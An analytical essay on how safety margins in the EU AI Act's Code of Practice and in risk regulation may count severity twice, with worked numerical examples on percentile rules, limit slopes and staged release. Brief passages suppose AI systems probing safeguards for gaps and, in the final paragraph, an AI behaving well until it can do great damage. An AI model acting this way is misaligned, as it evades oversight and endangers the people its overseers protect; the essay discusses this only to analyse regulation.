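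The Code is voluntary, but following it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Act requires companies to manage "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that arises from the abilities of the most capable models. The Code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety chapter.

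### How the margin works

Under the Code's Measure 4.1, a company first defines risk tiers for each systemic risk. The tiers must be measurable and must describe what a model can do, such as how much it could help someone build a weapon. Estimates of risk are optional, so a company can set tiers for all four risks without stating the probability of any harm. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) loosely summarises the measure as requiring thresholds for acceptable risk.

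The company must then explain how its use of the tiers keeps the risk acceptable, but it decides for itself what "acceptable" means. When it compares a model with the tiers, it must include a safety margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allows for limitations, changes and uncertainties in the sources of the risk, the assessment and the safeguards.

### The margin as an allowance for error

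The second condition is about how far the company can trust its own assessment. A model may become more dangerous after the company tests it, for example if users build better tools around it. The test may also miss abilities the model already has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that testers may give a model fewer attempts, less computing time or weaker tools than users will have later. A model that completes a dangerous task in 5% of single attempts has about a 40% chance of completing it at least once in ten independent attempts.

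Safeguards can fail too. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in testing, so the company estimates that 1% of the original risk remains. If there is a 5% chance that attackers will find a way to get around the filter completely, the average remaining risk is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 100%, or about 6%. The company should therefore allow for a risk six times its estimate, whether an attack would kill 100 people or 10,000. A model that is safe because it lacks the dangerous ability needs no such allowance, since its safety doesn't depend on a filter.

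The Code applies this logic to safeguard testing. Companies must test a safeguard more thoroughly the more their decision depends on it. They should also consider how accurate similar assessments have been in the past, much like the study of past safety claims that Bishop and colleagues suggested.

Other parts of the Code tie caution to uncertainty. A company can skip some steps, including independent outside testing, for a model that is no riskier than one that has already passed. The comparison must include "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which the Code justifies only by uncertainties such as missing information and measurement error. A company that needs outside testers but can't find qualified ones must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. METR's (2025) outline of a framework based on the Code lists safety margins next to scientific standards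 for valid and reproducible tests.

The Code's recital on precaution also fits this reading. It gives the precautionary principle particular importance where missing or poor data prevent a complete assessment, which is a reason for caution about poorly understood risks whether the harm is large or small.

### The margin as an allowance for severity

The first condition is harder to interpret. The AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so a margin that is "appropriate for the systemic risk" could reasonably be wider when the harm is worse.

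The Code permits companies to express risk as a score. Suppose a company multiplies the yearly frequency of an accident by the number of deaths and accepts scores up to 0.01, the figure behind the British line. A system that could kill 100 people, with an estimated frequency of 0.5 in 10,000 a year, would score 0.005. So would a system that could kill 10,000 people, with an estimated frequency of 0.5 in a million a year.

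If the two estimates are equally unreliable, a margin that covers only error is the same for both. Multiplying both scores by 1.5 raises each to 0.0075, and both systems pass. If the company instead multiplies the second score by 3 because more people could die, it gets 0.015 and the system fails. The deaths then count twice, in the score and in the margin. They would count a third time if the company also set a lower score limit for more severe harms.

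But a margin for severity doesn't always count it twice. Suppose the company accepts a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year for every harm, whatever the number of deaths. A margin 100 times wider for the system that could kill 10,000 people would then count severity only once. The effective limit would be 1 in a million a year, the same as on the British line. So the first condition can correct a limit that ignores severity, or count severity again if the limit already includes it.

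Uncertainty can be counted twice in the same way. A mean estimate of risk is already higher when the evidence is weak, so a company that uses the mean needs an extra safety margin only for errors the mean leaves out, such as a route to disaster that nobody considered.

### Which reading is better?

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) interprets a different part of the Code, about who in a company should be responsible for managing risk. It considers that part's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, as well as the EU law principles of proportionality and *effet utile* (that a provision should have a practical effect). The same methods can help interpret the margin.

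The best argument for the severity reading is *effet utile*, the presumption that drafters include each provision for a reason. If the first condition only required companies to allow for uncertainty, it would add nothing to the second.

But it can have an effect without counting severity again. The Code lists features that can make a risk systemic, such as being hard to reverse or able to develop faster than safeguards can respond. Either can justify a wider margin even when two harms would kill the same number of people. A company may have weeks to notice and correct a mistake about one risk but only hours for another, so a mistake about the second is more likely to lead to harm.

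The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk. A margin that repeats an allowance already made in the tiers is hard to call necessary. The drafters also used the word "severity" when they wanted a requirement to depend on it. For example, companies must report serious incidents in detail "appropriate for the severity of the incident", but Measure 4.1 mentions only "the systemic risk".

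The recital on proportionality mainly supports more scrutiny when risks are greater, in the form of more detailed documentation and reporting. As in the debate over inductive risk, this scrutiny improves the estimate in a way that a higher standard of proof doesn't.

The better reading is therefore that the margin should cover error and features such as irreversibility, and should reflect severity only if the tiers don't. But the text doesn't forbid a company from counting severity in both the tiers and the margin. Under its own terms, the Code is also to be interpreted in light of its purpose, assessing and reducing systemic risk, which a cautious company could cite in favour of a wider margin.

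### Explaining the margin to the regulator

Under Measure 7.2, a company must give the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a detailed justification for accepting a model's risks. It must describe the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

This gives the AI Office a way to find out whether a margin covers uncertainty or severity. Suppose a company uses a margin of 3 for biological attacks and 1.5 for cyberattacks. The AI Office could ask what evidence would justify lowering the 3 to 1.5. If better test results would be enough, the margin covers uncertainty. If no evidence would be enough, because biological attacks could kill more people, the margin covers severity, and the company should show that its tiers don't already account for it.

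Outsiders may not be able to ask the same question. The Code requires companies to publish summaries of their reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it lets them remove sensitive information. A summary could mention a margin without giving its size or the reason for it.

The AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the Office can request technical documents, evaluate models, demand corrections and impose fines. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests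 covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

None of these accounts describes a dispute over the size of a margin. But the AI Office can demand any information it needs to check compliance, so it could ask for the reasoning behind a company's margin. Incidents also help in judging how wide a margin should be, because they show how often companies' earlier assessments were wrong.

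A company can also narrow its margin by monitoring a model after release. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that, at a July 2026 meeting, the AI Office and the companies that had signed the Code discussed using information about how people use models in practice to support risk assessments. A company that starts with a wide margin because it doesn't know how people will use its model could reduce the margin as that information comes in, much as an aircraft manufacturer can relax cautious assumptions after years of service.

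### Measuring only the added risk

The same meeting dealt with marginal risk, the difference between the risk with a new model and the risk at some baseline, such as the company's previous model, a competitor's model or a world without AI. According to the German article *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*, the AI Office will accept clauses that rely on marginal risk only in exceptional circumstances and under strict requirements for proof and procedure.

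Strict proof can't keep risk under a fixed limit if each model is compared only with the one before. Suppose a company's first model has a risk of 0.5 in a million a year, and each new model may add up to 10% to the risk of the previous one. After ten increases of 10%, the risk is about 1.3 in a million, above the limit of 1 in a million for an accident that kills 10,000 people. This could happen even if the company proved with near certainty that each increase was within the 10% allowance. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic and warns that comparisons with competitors may make it worse.

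A company could therefore demand very strong evidence about grave harms while its effective limit on them becomes looser. An outsider who looked only at the standard of proof would think the company was being especially cautious.

### Thresholds without probabilities

Company frameworks mostly rely on capability thresholds, but the consequences of crossing one differ between companies. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* compares frameworks from 2025. In Meta's, crossing a threshold can mean that the company doesn't release a model or stops developing it. In Anthropic's and OpenAI's, it triggers safety and security measures. Making a threshold stricter for more severe harms therefore has a larger effect under Meta's approach, where it could block a model, than under the others, where it might only bring safeguards in earlier. Developers also often leave out the safety margins that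 the Code requires.

A company can count severity twice even if its framework has no separate margin, because it can build caution into the threshold itself without saying how much it added or why.

Suppose a company gives a model two tests of 100 tasks each. The first measures how well the model could help with a cyberattack that would kill 100 people, and the second measures the same for a biological attack that would kill 10,000. The company sets a lower threshold for the second test because the harm is worse. It then lowers both thresholds by ten points in case the tests miss some abilities, and lowers the second by another ten, again because the harm is worse.

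| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial threshold | 60 | 40 |
| Allowance for test error | 10 | 10 |
| Further allowance for severity | 0 | 10 |
| Score at which the company acts | 50 | 20 |

The company seems to have counted severity twice, but the scores alone can't show whether it has been too cautious. That depends on how much more likely an attack becomes as the score rises, which the company hasn't estimated.

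Suppose researchers later find that a score of 60 on either test corresponds to a frequency of 1 in 10,000 a year, and that every ten points below that makes an attack ten times rarer. The initial threshold of 40 for biological attacks then corresponds to 1 in a million, which is the limit that a slope of −1 requires. Lowering the threshold by a further ten points, to 30, reduces the frequency to 1 in 10 million. The company then requires a frequency 1,000 times lower for 100 times as many deaths, so it has in effect chosen a slope of −1.5 without discussing one.

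Suppose instead that every ten points only halves the frequency. The initial threshold for biological attacks then makes them 4 times rarer than cyberattacks, and the further allowance makes them 8 times rarer. Even after adjusting for severity twice, the company is less strict than a slope of −1 would require.

Anyone can see how much weight probability limits give to severity by comparing the limits for 100 and 10,000 deaths, but when a company uses capability thresholds, neither it nor its critics can tell whether the total weight given to severity is too much or too little. Comparing scores across tests is also unreliable, because 40 correct answers on a hard biology test might indicate more danger than 60 on an easy cybersecurity test.

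Severity can also affect what kind of argument a company requires of itself. Anthropic's 2025 policy required "affirmative cases" for only some risks, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework likewise used safety cases for only some. Requiring a stricter argument for a more dangerous ability may be sensible, since a mistake would do more harm. But a company that has already lowered the threshold for that reason should be able to say what further problem the stricter argument addresses.

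### Proposals for numerical limits

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies define limits on risk itself, use them to help set capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. They consider risk limits more principled but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They think the limits should arguably guide decisions more directly if the estimates improve, and that regulators should ultimately set them.

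This would show where severity enters. A regulator could start by limiting the chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people to 1 in a million a year. Analysts would then estimate how likely such an attack is with models of different abilities. If they concluded that a model scoring 40 on the biological test would bring the risk to that limit, the threshold would be 40. An allowance of ten points for test error would lower it to 30. Anyone who wanted to lower it to 20 would have to identify another source of error or argue for a stricter limit.

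The middle step, from ability to probability, is the hard one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes work on scenario models that could supply this step, including the cybercrime models of Murray and colleagues, but considers the field immature. It also warns that a single number can hide uncertainty and look more precise than it is. In the example, a threshold of 40 would be misleading if the analysts thought the right figure could be anywhere from 10 to 70. They would have to report that range, and the regulator would have to decide whether to use the average risk or demand a given level of confidence.

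Some researchers want developers to write safety cases arguing that the probability of a catastrophe is below an acceptable level. This would make the risk limit explicit, but it wouldn't settle how confident the developer must be in the argument. A safety case also can't rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, so *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that safety cases could create a false sense of safety.

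Numerical limits also need someone with the authority to choose them. In aviation, the FAA, not the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic failures. For AI, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites proposals to take advice from the public or from panels that represent different interests. Their advice would be useful on severity, because how much worse 10,000 deaths are than 100 is not a technical question. It would be less useful on technical questions, such as how far a test might underestimate a model. A numerical limit may not be possible for harms such as discrimination, which are difficult to express as a frequency.

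None of these proposals addresses the objection that severity might be counted twice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* asks how companies can tie their criteria to real harms and apply them consistently, but not whether severity affects both the criteria and the margin. Koessler and colleagues would build extra caution about grave and irreversible harms into the limit. A company that followed their advice and then widened its margin under the Code for the same reason would count severity twice.

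## When do the two adjustments together rule out a system that the limit alone would allow?

Counting severity twice changes the decision only for systems whose risk is below the limit, but not far below it. A system whose risk is far below the limit will pass even a very strict test, and one whose risk is above the limit should fail in any case. Under a few assumptions, we can work out which systems are affected.

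The systems below could each kill 10,000 people in one accident, so the example limit for each is 1 in a million a year. Each estimate is lognormal with a spread of 1.2.

### Three rules and four systems

Under a mean rule, the regulator compares the mean estimate with the limit. Under a fixed-percentile rule, it uses the 95th percentile, however many people an accident could kill. At this spread, the 95th percentile is 3.5 times the mean. Under a severity-scaled rule, the regulator uses the 95th percentile for an accident that could kill 100 people and the 99.9th for one that could kill 10,000. The 99.9th percentile is about 20 times the mean, because it lies 3.09 standard deviations above the centre of the bell curve and exp(3.09 × 1.2 − 1.2²/2) is about 20.

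| Mean estimate per year | 95th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Mean rule | Fixed-percentile rule | Severity-scaled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 100 million | 0.07 in a million | 0.4 in a million | approve | approve | approve |
| 2 in 10 million | 0.7 in a million | 4 in a million | approve | approve | refuse |
| 5 in 10 million | 1.8 in a million | 10 in a million | approve | refuse | refuse |
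| 2 in a million | 7 in a million | 40 in a million | refuse | refuse | refuse |

The system with a mean of 5 in 10 million already fails the fixed-percentile rule, so scaling the proof with severity makes no difference to it. Only the system with a mean of 2 in 10 million, which we can call the borderline system, fails because of severity-scaling alone. Its mean risk is a fifth of the limit, and given the estimate, we can be about 97% confident that it meets the limit. At this spread, severity-scaling alone rules out systems with means between about 1 in 20 million and 1 in 3.5 million.

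Another system could kill 100 people and has a mean of 2 in 100,000 a year. The limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000, so this system's mean, like the borderline system's, is a fifth of its limit. Both systems have a spread of 1.2 and cause 0.002 expected deaths a year. The regulator with the severity-scaled rule approves the 100-death system but refuses the borderline one.

### The effective slope

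The example limit has a slope of −1, but the severity-scaled rule makes it steeper in practice. A system that could kill 100 people passes if its mean is below 1 in 35,000 a year, which is the limit divided by 3.5. One that could kill 10,000 passes if its mean is below 1 in 20 million, the limit divided by 20. When deaths rise a hundredfold, the accepted mean therefore falls by a factor of about 570, or roughly 100 to the power of 1.4, so the regulator is in effect using a slope of −1.4. The rule treats 10,000 deaths in one accident as about 570 times as bad as 100 deaths, while the published limit implies 100 times.

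The result depends on the spread. The 99.9th and 95th percentiles are 3.09 and 1.645 standard deviations above the centre, so dividing one by the other gives exp(1.445*s*). Between 100 and 10,000 deaths, the effective slope is therefore

−(1 + 1.445*s* / ln 100), or about −(1 + 0.31*s*)

| Spread of both estimates | Effective slope |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.1 |
| 1.2 | −1.4 |
| 2 | −1.6 |
| 3.2 | −2.0 |

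NRC slides give an example near the top of the table, a frequency with a median of 4.6 in 100,000 and a 95th percentile of 7.8 in 100,000. If that estimate is lognormal, its spread is about 0.3, and severity-scaling would hardly matter. With a spread of 3.2, the same rule is as steep as the Dutch line.

A regulator with a severity-scaled rule can't say how much weight it gives to large accidents without first saying how good the evidence is. Bedford (2013), in *Decision Making for Group Risk Reduction*, argues that writers on F-N curves have confused disaster aversion, a dislike of many deaths in one accident, with risk aversion, by which he means a response to uncertainty about accident frequency. The usual formula for summing up an F-N curve has one number that supposedly controls risk aversion. He shows that the formula gives extra weight to large accidents but ignores uncertainty about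 how often accidents happen. His alternative has a separate number for each attitude.

A regulator could use Bedford's distinction to set its aversion to disasters and its aversion to uncertainty openly and separately. The severity-scaled rule ties them together, because a larger death toll increases the penalty for uncertainty. That link needs its own argument, such as Hill's, in addition to any argument for disliking disasters or uncertainty.

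### Refusals that come from the limit alone

The four estimates assume that the analysis behind them is sound. Suppose the regulator allows for a 1% chance that the analysis is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. As in the example from Bishop and colleagues, this doubt adds about 1 in 100,000 to the mean, which is ten times the limit. All four systems then fail the mean rule, including the one whose mean was 50 times below the limit. The low limit alone causes these refusals, since the regulator has not raised the standard of proof.

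Under the fixed-percentile rule, the regulator would still approve the borderline system, even though this doubt raises its mean risk to ten times the limit. The 1% of cases in which the analysis is wrong all lie above the 95th percentile, so that percentile rises only from 0.7 to about 0.8 in a million. Under the severity-scaled rule, the regulator would reject the system, because the 99.9th percentile is now 1 in 1,000.

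This is the best practical argument for severity-scaling. Regulators who already use a percentile and worry about rare but very large errors need a higher percentile when the limit is lower. But a mean rule also accounts for these errors, without referring to the number of deaths, as long as analysts include doubt about their own argument in the mean.

As with the industrial safety valves, the limit accounts for most of the testing required. If a system has run for *n* years without an accident, the highest accident frequency consistent with that record is about 3.0/*n* per year at 95% confidence and 6.9/*n* at 99.9%. Showing at 95% confidence that a system meets the limit for accidents with 100 deaths therefore takes about 30,000 accident-free years. For accidents with 10,000 deaths, it takes about 3 million years at 95% and 6.9 million at 99.9%. The lower limit multiplies the testing by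 100, while the higher confidence multiplies it by only 2.3.

With 1,000 identical installations, those figures become 30 years, 3,000 years and 6,900 years. Raising the requirement from 3,000 years to 6,900 makes no difference to an operator that can't run its fleet for 3,000. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on judging the machine-learning parts of self-driving cars, likewise argues that road testing would take an impractical number of miles to reveal anything useful about rare catastrophic failures. Engineers then have to rely on other evidence, such as near misses, simulations and analysis of the design.

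With that other evidence, severity-scaling can impose a larger burden. A lognormal estimate with a spread of 1.2 must have a mean 5.7 times lower to pass at the 99.9th percentile than at the 95th. The operator has to make the system safer by that factor or find evidence that narrows the spread.

### What a refusal costs

The borderline system causes an average of one death every 500 years. If it would also save one life a year, perhaps by making a medicine cheaper, refusing it would lose 500 lives for each one protected. To justify this, the regulator would have to count each death in the accident 500 times as heavily as a life the system saves.

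A similar objection applies to the limit. The system with a mean of 2 in a million fails every rule in the table, but it causes only one death every 50 years and might save far more lives. Koessler and colleagues reply that activities with greater benefits should get a higher limit. They argue that regulators should always consider benefits when they set the limit, even though guidance often tells them to ignore benefits once a risk is above it.

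That reply makes severity-scaling harder to defend. Suppose a regulator weighs benefits against harms and sets the limit at 1 in a million. If it then applies the limit to the 99.9th percentile, a system with this spread can pass only if its mean is no higher than 1 in 20 million. Nobody weighed the benefits against that stricter figure, and the public may not know that the regulator is using it.

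Weighing the benefits is hard. According to Koessler and colleagues, shipping regulators worked out how much benefit to society justifies one expected death. They calculated the ratio for aviation, which has good accident records, using company revenue as the measure of benefit, and then applied it to ships. For AI, revenue would leave out much of the benefit, such as basic scientific advances that many people use without paying.

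Refusing a new system can also leave a greater risk in place. Nichols and Zeckhauser observe that companies have to prove new products safe, while existing products stay in use until someone proves them dangerous. The risks of whatever the new product would replace often go unassessed. Suppose the borderline system would replace an old plant that could have the same accident, with a mean risk of 3 in a million a year. Approving the new system would cut expected deaths from 0.03 to 0.002 a year. If a regulator refuses it and never reassesses the old plant, people remain exposed to 15 times the new system's risk.

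Koessler and colleagues describe a trade-off between false negatives, where a dangerous system passes, and false positives, where a safe one fails. If the regulator has already followed their advice and set a lower limit for irreversible harms, it needs some further justification for the extra refusals caused by also requiring stronger proof.

### Irreversible harm and the value of waiting

The most obvious possible reason to rule out such a system is that a catastrophe can't be undone, whereas a regulator can reverse a refusal later. This gives waiting a value that a comparison of expected deaths leaves out, but only if waiting produces information that could change the decision.

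Suppose the borderline system saves only 0.005 lives a year, or one every 200 years. Its expected net benefit is 0.005 − 0.002 = 0.003 lives a year. But the estimate implies about a 9% chance that its true frequency is above 5 in 10 million, in which case it kills more people than it saves. Suppose also that a year of study would reveal the true frequency. A regulator who waits for the result, and approves the system only if it saves more lives than it takes, can expect a net benefit of about 0.0034 lives a year from then on. This gain is small and requires giving up one year of use, so waiting is the better choice if the system would otherwise stay in use for more than about eight years.

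With a benefit of one life a year, however, the study could change the decision only by showing that the true frequency is above 1 in 10,000, which is 500 times the mean. Under the estimate, the chance of that is about 4 in a billion, so waiting would lose a life and almost certainly leave the decision unchanged.

Even in the first case, the regulator could do better by approving the system and studying it during use, as long as it can withdraw the approval. Waiting is better only if the approval is hard to reverse. For example, a company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

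The deaths in an accident are irreversible however well the system is understood, and whether it kills 100 people or 10,000. An irreversible approval is a separate problem, and it can justify delay when better evidence is on the way. A regulator worried about that problem should ask for more evidence before any release that can't be reversed, including releases that threaten fewer people.

### A pause or a permanent ban

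A refusal under the severity-scaled rule may be temporary, depending on what evidence the developer can get. The borderline system's median estimate is about 1 in 10 million. Suppose two more studies, independent of the first and equally good, give the same median. The spread of the combined estimate falls from 1.2 to 1.2/√3, or about 0.7. The 99.9th percentile then falls to about 0.8 in a million, so the system passes without any change to it.

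If the developer can carry out the studies in a year, the rule causes a pause. But if all three studies use the same model and the same few experts, they can't narrow the spread much. If no better evidence is available, the rule amounts to a permanent ban on a system whose mean risk is a fifth of the limit, and the regulator doesn't have to announce or defend the ban.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, makes the most forceful case for counting the cost of delay. He considers AI that is far more capable than people, and looks only at the interests of people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks such AI could cure most of what kills them. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without this AI and 1,400 years with it. If *x* is the chance that the AI kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when

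(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. The answer depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If people could expect 60 years instead, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom notes that *x* in the model can also stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, the formula accepts the certain death of 97 people in every 100 so that the other three can live for 1,400 years each. Most people would think that monstrous, which suggests that average life expectancy is not the only thing that counts. The model also leaves out everyone who might be born later, whom extinction would prevent from living. Bostrom leaves that perspective for future work.

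His results about timing are more relevant to a regulator. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to pause for months or a few years after the system is built but before its general release, since researchers can learn much more from the real system than from its predecessors. When he adds safety tests to the model, the best plan is to launch soon if the tests go well and wait if they go badly. The system fails each test with a probability equal to its true chance of catastrophe, so the tests can identify a very dangerous system but can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% one. A system with a risk of 1 in a million would almost always pass such tests, and so would one with a risk 100 times higher.

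Bostrom also lists ways a pause can backfire. It may come too early and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help. It may push the work to less careful developers or into secret military programmes. A short pause may also become permanent, because somebody has a reason to delay on each new launch date. He thinks this last danger is smallest when a leading company pauses by itself, since competitors eventually catch up, and greatest under a strictly enforced global ban.

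If Bostrom is right about the benefits, the limit of 1 in a million is itself far too strict for this kind of AI, and dropping the demand for stronger proof when the harm is more severe would not help much. For the second adjustment, his argument mainly shows that a refusal needs an end date, or at least a description of the evidence that would end it.

### The case for a very high bar

Collman, Rogero and Brewer take the opposite view, because nobody knows how bad the worst outcome of frontier AI could be. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, part of a series of personal views from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, they point out that builders can estimate the worst case for a construction project, since its failure will not kill a billion people. The leading AI developers themselves talk about extinction.

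A review of the 2023 and 2025 safety frameworks of five AI companies found that none stated how much residual risk was acceptable. The frameworks list known dangers and guard against them, but a developer can't list dangers it hasn't imagined. The frameworks also mostly make no allowance for false negatives, which are dangerous abilities that a test misses. The problem is worse if an AI system searches for gaps in the safeguards. Collman and colleagues write that in computer security, a defence that covers 99% of the possible routes may succeed only 1% of the time, because attackers look for the route it leaves open.

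These are strong reasons to distrust a low estimate, but they don't require a second allowance for severity. Most of them concern argument doubt, which can raise a mean estimate far above the limit. Collman and colleagues think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligent AI with today's understanding. On that view, such a system fails a limit of 1 in a million under any of the three rules.

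The limit line can also account for uncertainty about how many people would die. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an accident with the borderline system would spread and kill all 8 billion people instead of 10,000. The mean frequency of an accident that large is 1% of 2 in 10 million, or 2 in a billion. The example limit for 8 billion deaths is about 1 in 800 billion, so the system is about 1,600 times over that limit and fails the mean rule. To catch this, the regulator only needs to plot the whole curve, including outcomes that seem unlikely.

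Collman and colleagues recommend something close to a mean rule. They want companies to estimate the total risk from known and unknown sources and to stop if it exceeds the expected benefits. They also want companies to publish how reliable their safeguards are, how much residual risk they accept, and how they trade off false positives against false negatives. If a company published this trade-off for every type of harm, outsiders could see whether its standard of proof becomes stricter as severity rises, and ask why.

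A related argument compares AI with other dangerous technologies. US standards for highway bridges aim for about a 1 in 4,300 chance of failure over a 75-year life, or roughly 3 in a million a year. Koessler and colleagues report that in the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Some people conclude that it is absurd to accept a chance of several per cent that AI will kill everyone, and that great caution is worth more than a well-calibrated estimate.

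The comparison supports a very low limit for AI, but it doesn't show that the standard of proof should rise too, because the figures are limits on probability. In the same field, the American nuclear regulator compares its thresholds with mean estimates. Caution also can't entirely replace calibration, because a regulator needs some estimate of the risk to know whether a measure is cautious or only expensive.

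A better argument for the extra refusals is that assessors may be too sure of themselves. If the borderline system's median is right but its spread should be 2 instead of 1.2, its mean would be about 0.7 in a million, still below the limit. With a spread above about 2.2, the mean would exceed the limit, and the severity-scaled rule's refusal would have been correct. A spread of 2.2 means the 95th percentile is about 37 times the median, not 7 times as the assessor thought. Errors of that size are plausible for new technologies.

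But the same mistake about the spread would also make the system that could kill 100 people exceed its own limit. Overconfidence justifies a stricter percentile for the deadlier system only if assessors are more overconfident about deadlier systems. They may be, since estimates of catastrophe are rarely checked against events, but the regulator should then correct the spread of any estimate that hasn't been checked. Otherwise, Nichols and Zeckhauser warn, officials who discover that assessors always exaggerate start to discount the estimates and fall back on whatever is affordable or politically convenient.

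Refusing a system that the limit alone would allow therefore seems justified only in the few cases where the regulator can't get a credible estimate of the mean risk, approval would be hard to reverse, and waiting is likely to bring better evidence. None of these conditions depends on the number of deaths, though all three may be more common for catastrophic harms. In other cases, a system should pass if its mean risk, including doubt about the safety argument, is below the limit.

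### Remedies

A regulator who wants to avoid counting severity twice can use a mean rule, one percentile for all harms, or a limit line with a steeper published slope. The table shows how each applies to an accident that could kill 10,000 people, with the severity-scaled rule for comparison. The steeper line passes through 1 in 10,000 a year at 100 deaths and has a slope of −1.4, so the limit at 10,000 deaths is about 1 in 6 million a year. The regulator compares the mean with that limit.

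| System | Mean rule | 95th percentile for all harms | Slope of −1.4 | Severity-scaled rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borderline system | approve | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Mean of 5 in 10 million | approve | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| Borderline system, with 1% doubt about the analysis | refuse | approve | refuse | refuse |
| Frequency known to be about 0.8 in a million | approve | approve | refuse | approve |

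The mean rule gives the best answers in this table, but it depends on the mean being honest and complete. Nichols and Zeckhauser call it a goal for long-range reform, because several steps in estimating cancer risks require choosing between models, and nobody can objectively judge how likely each model is to be right. Until that changes, they would collect subjective probabilities from several experts. They also want scientists to report the range of estimates with the probability of each, so that officials can see how much of the mean comes from unlikely cases. For AI, where developers often supply the estimates, a regulator would also want outsiders to set the figure for argument doubt.

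A single percentile is easier to check because nobody has to describe the extreme tail. It leaves the slope of the limit unchanged if estimates are equally uncertain at every severity. However, it misses a 1% chance of a very large error, as the third row shows. A regulator could require a system to pass both the 95th percentile and the mean, with neither requirement depending on the number of deaths.

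Testing each danger separately at a high percentile can also make a rule stricter without anyone having decided that it should be. According to Koessler and colleagues, US rules for rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and the blast). They now have one limit of 100 in a million for all three, so the total hardly changed. Under a mean rule, the two versions are almost equally strict, because the means add up. Under a percentile rule, separate limits can be much stricter. If the three risks are independent, equally large and have a spread of 1.2, the 99.9th percentile of each is 20 times its mean, but the 99.9th percentile of the total is only about 10 times the total mean. Splitting the limit into three would then make the rule about twice as strict.

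A steeper published slope suits a regulator who thinks that 10,000 deaths at once are more than 100 times as bad as 100. The public can see the figure and argue about it. But as the comparison with Hill's rule showed, a lower limit also rules out deadly systems whose risk is well known, like the one in the last row.

The published limit probably matters more than any of these choices. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year across industries and countries. Those limits differ by a factor of 100,000, while the two percentiles in the severity-scaled rule differ by a factor of 5.7. Debating the limit openly would do more to settle how cautious society wants to be.

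Staged release is a different kind of remedy because it limits how many people face the risk while the evidence is weak. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) proposes releasing self-driving cars once their expected safety is acceptable, even if much uncertainty remains. This could keep the overall risk tolerable if the developer can rely on road feedback to reduce that uncertainty quickly. The proposal resembles the bootstrapping that Bloomfield and Rushby describe for new aircraft.

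For example, the borderline system with a 1% doubt about its analysis has a mean risk of about 10 in a million a year at full scale. If the risk is proportional to use, running it at 5% of full scale lowers the mean to about 0.5 in a million, which is below the limit. Suppose there are about 10,000 near misses for every accident. If the analysis is wrong, and accidents would happen once in 1,000 years at full scale, the operator should see about 10 near misses a year at full scale, or one every two years at 5%. If the analysis is right, the operator should see almost none.

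After a little over five years at 5% with no near misses, the doubt falls from 1% to about 0.08%. The mean at full scale is then just below 1 in a million, so the mean rule allows a full release. The operator could reach full release sooner by expanding in steps as the doubt shrinks. If near misses occur, the regulator learns that the analysis was wrong before most people have faced the risk. The regulator never needs a standard of proof that depends on the number of deaths.

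A developer could also start with the easiest conditions. *CUBICS* estimates a separate failure probability for each driving situation, and the developer could use figures like these to release a car first where the evidence is strongest.

This reasoning assumes that near misses give warning of accidents and that a small release carries a small share of the risk. Both assumptions hold better for cars and chemical plants than for some AI risks. The first would fail if an AI system behaved well until it had a chance to do great damage. The second would fail if a single stolen copy of a model were enough to cause the catastrophe. Limiting a release to 5% of users might then reduce the risk by much less than a factor of 20, and the regulator would have to rely on what it could learn before the first copy left the laboratory.
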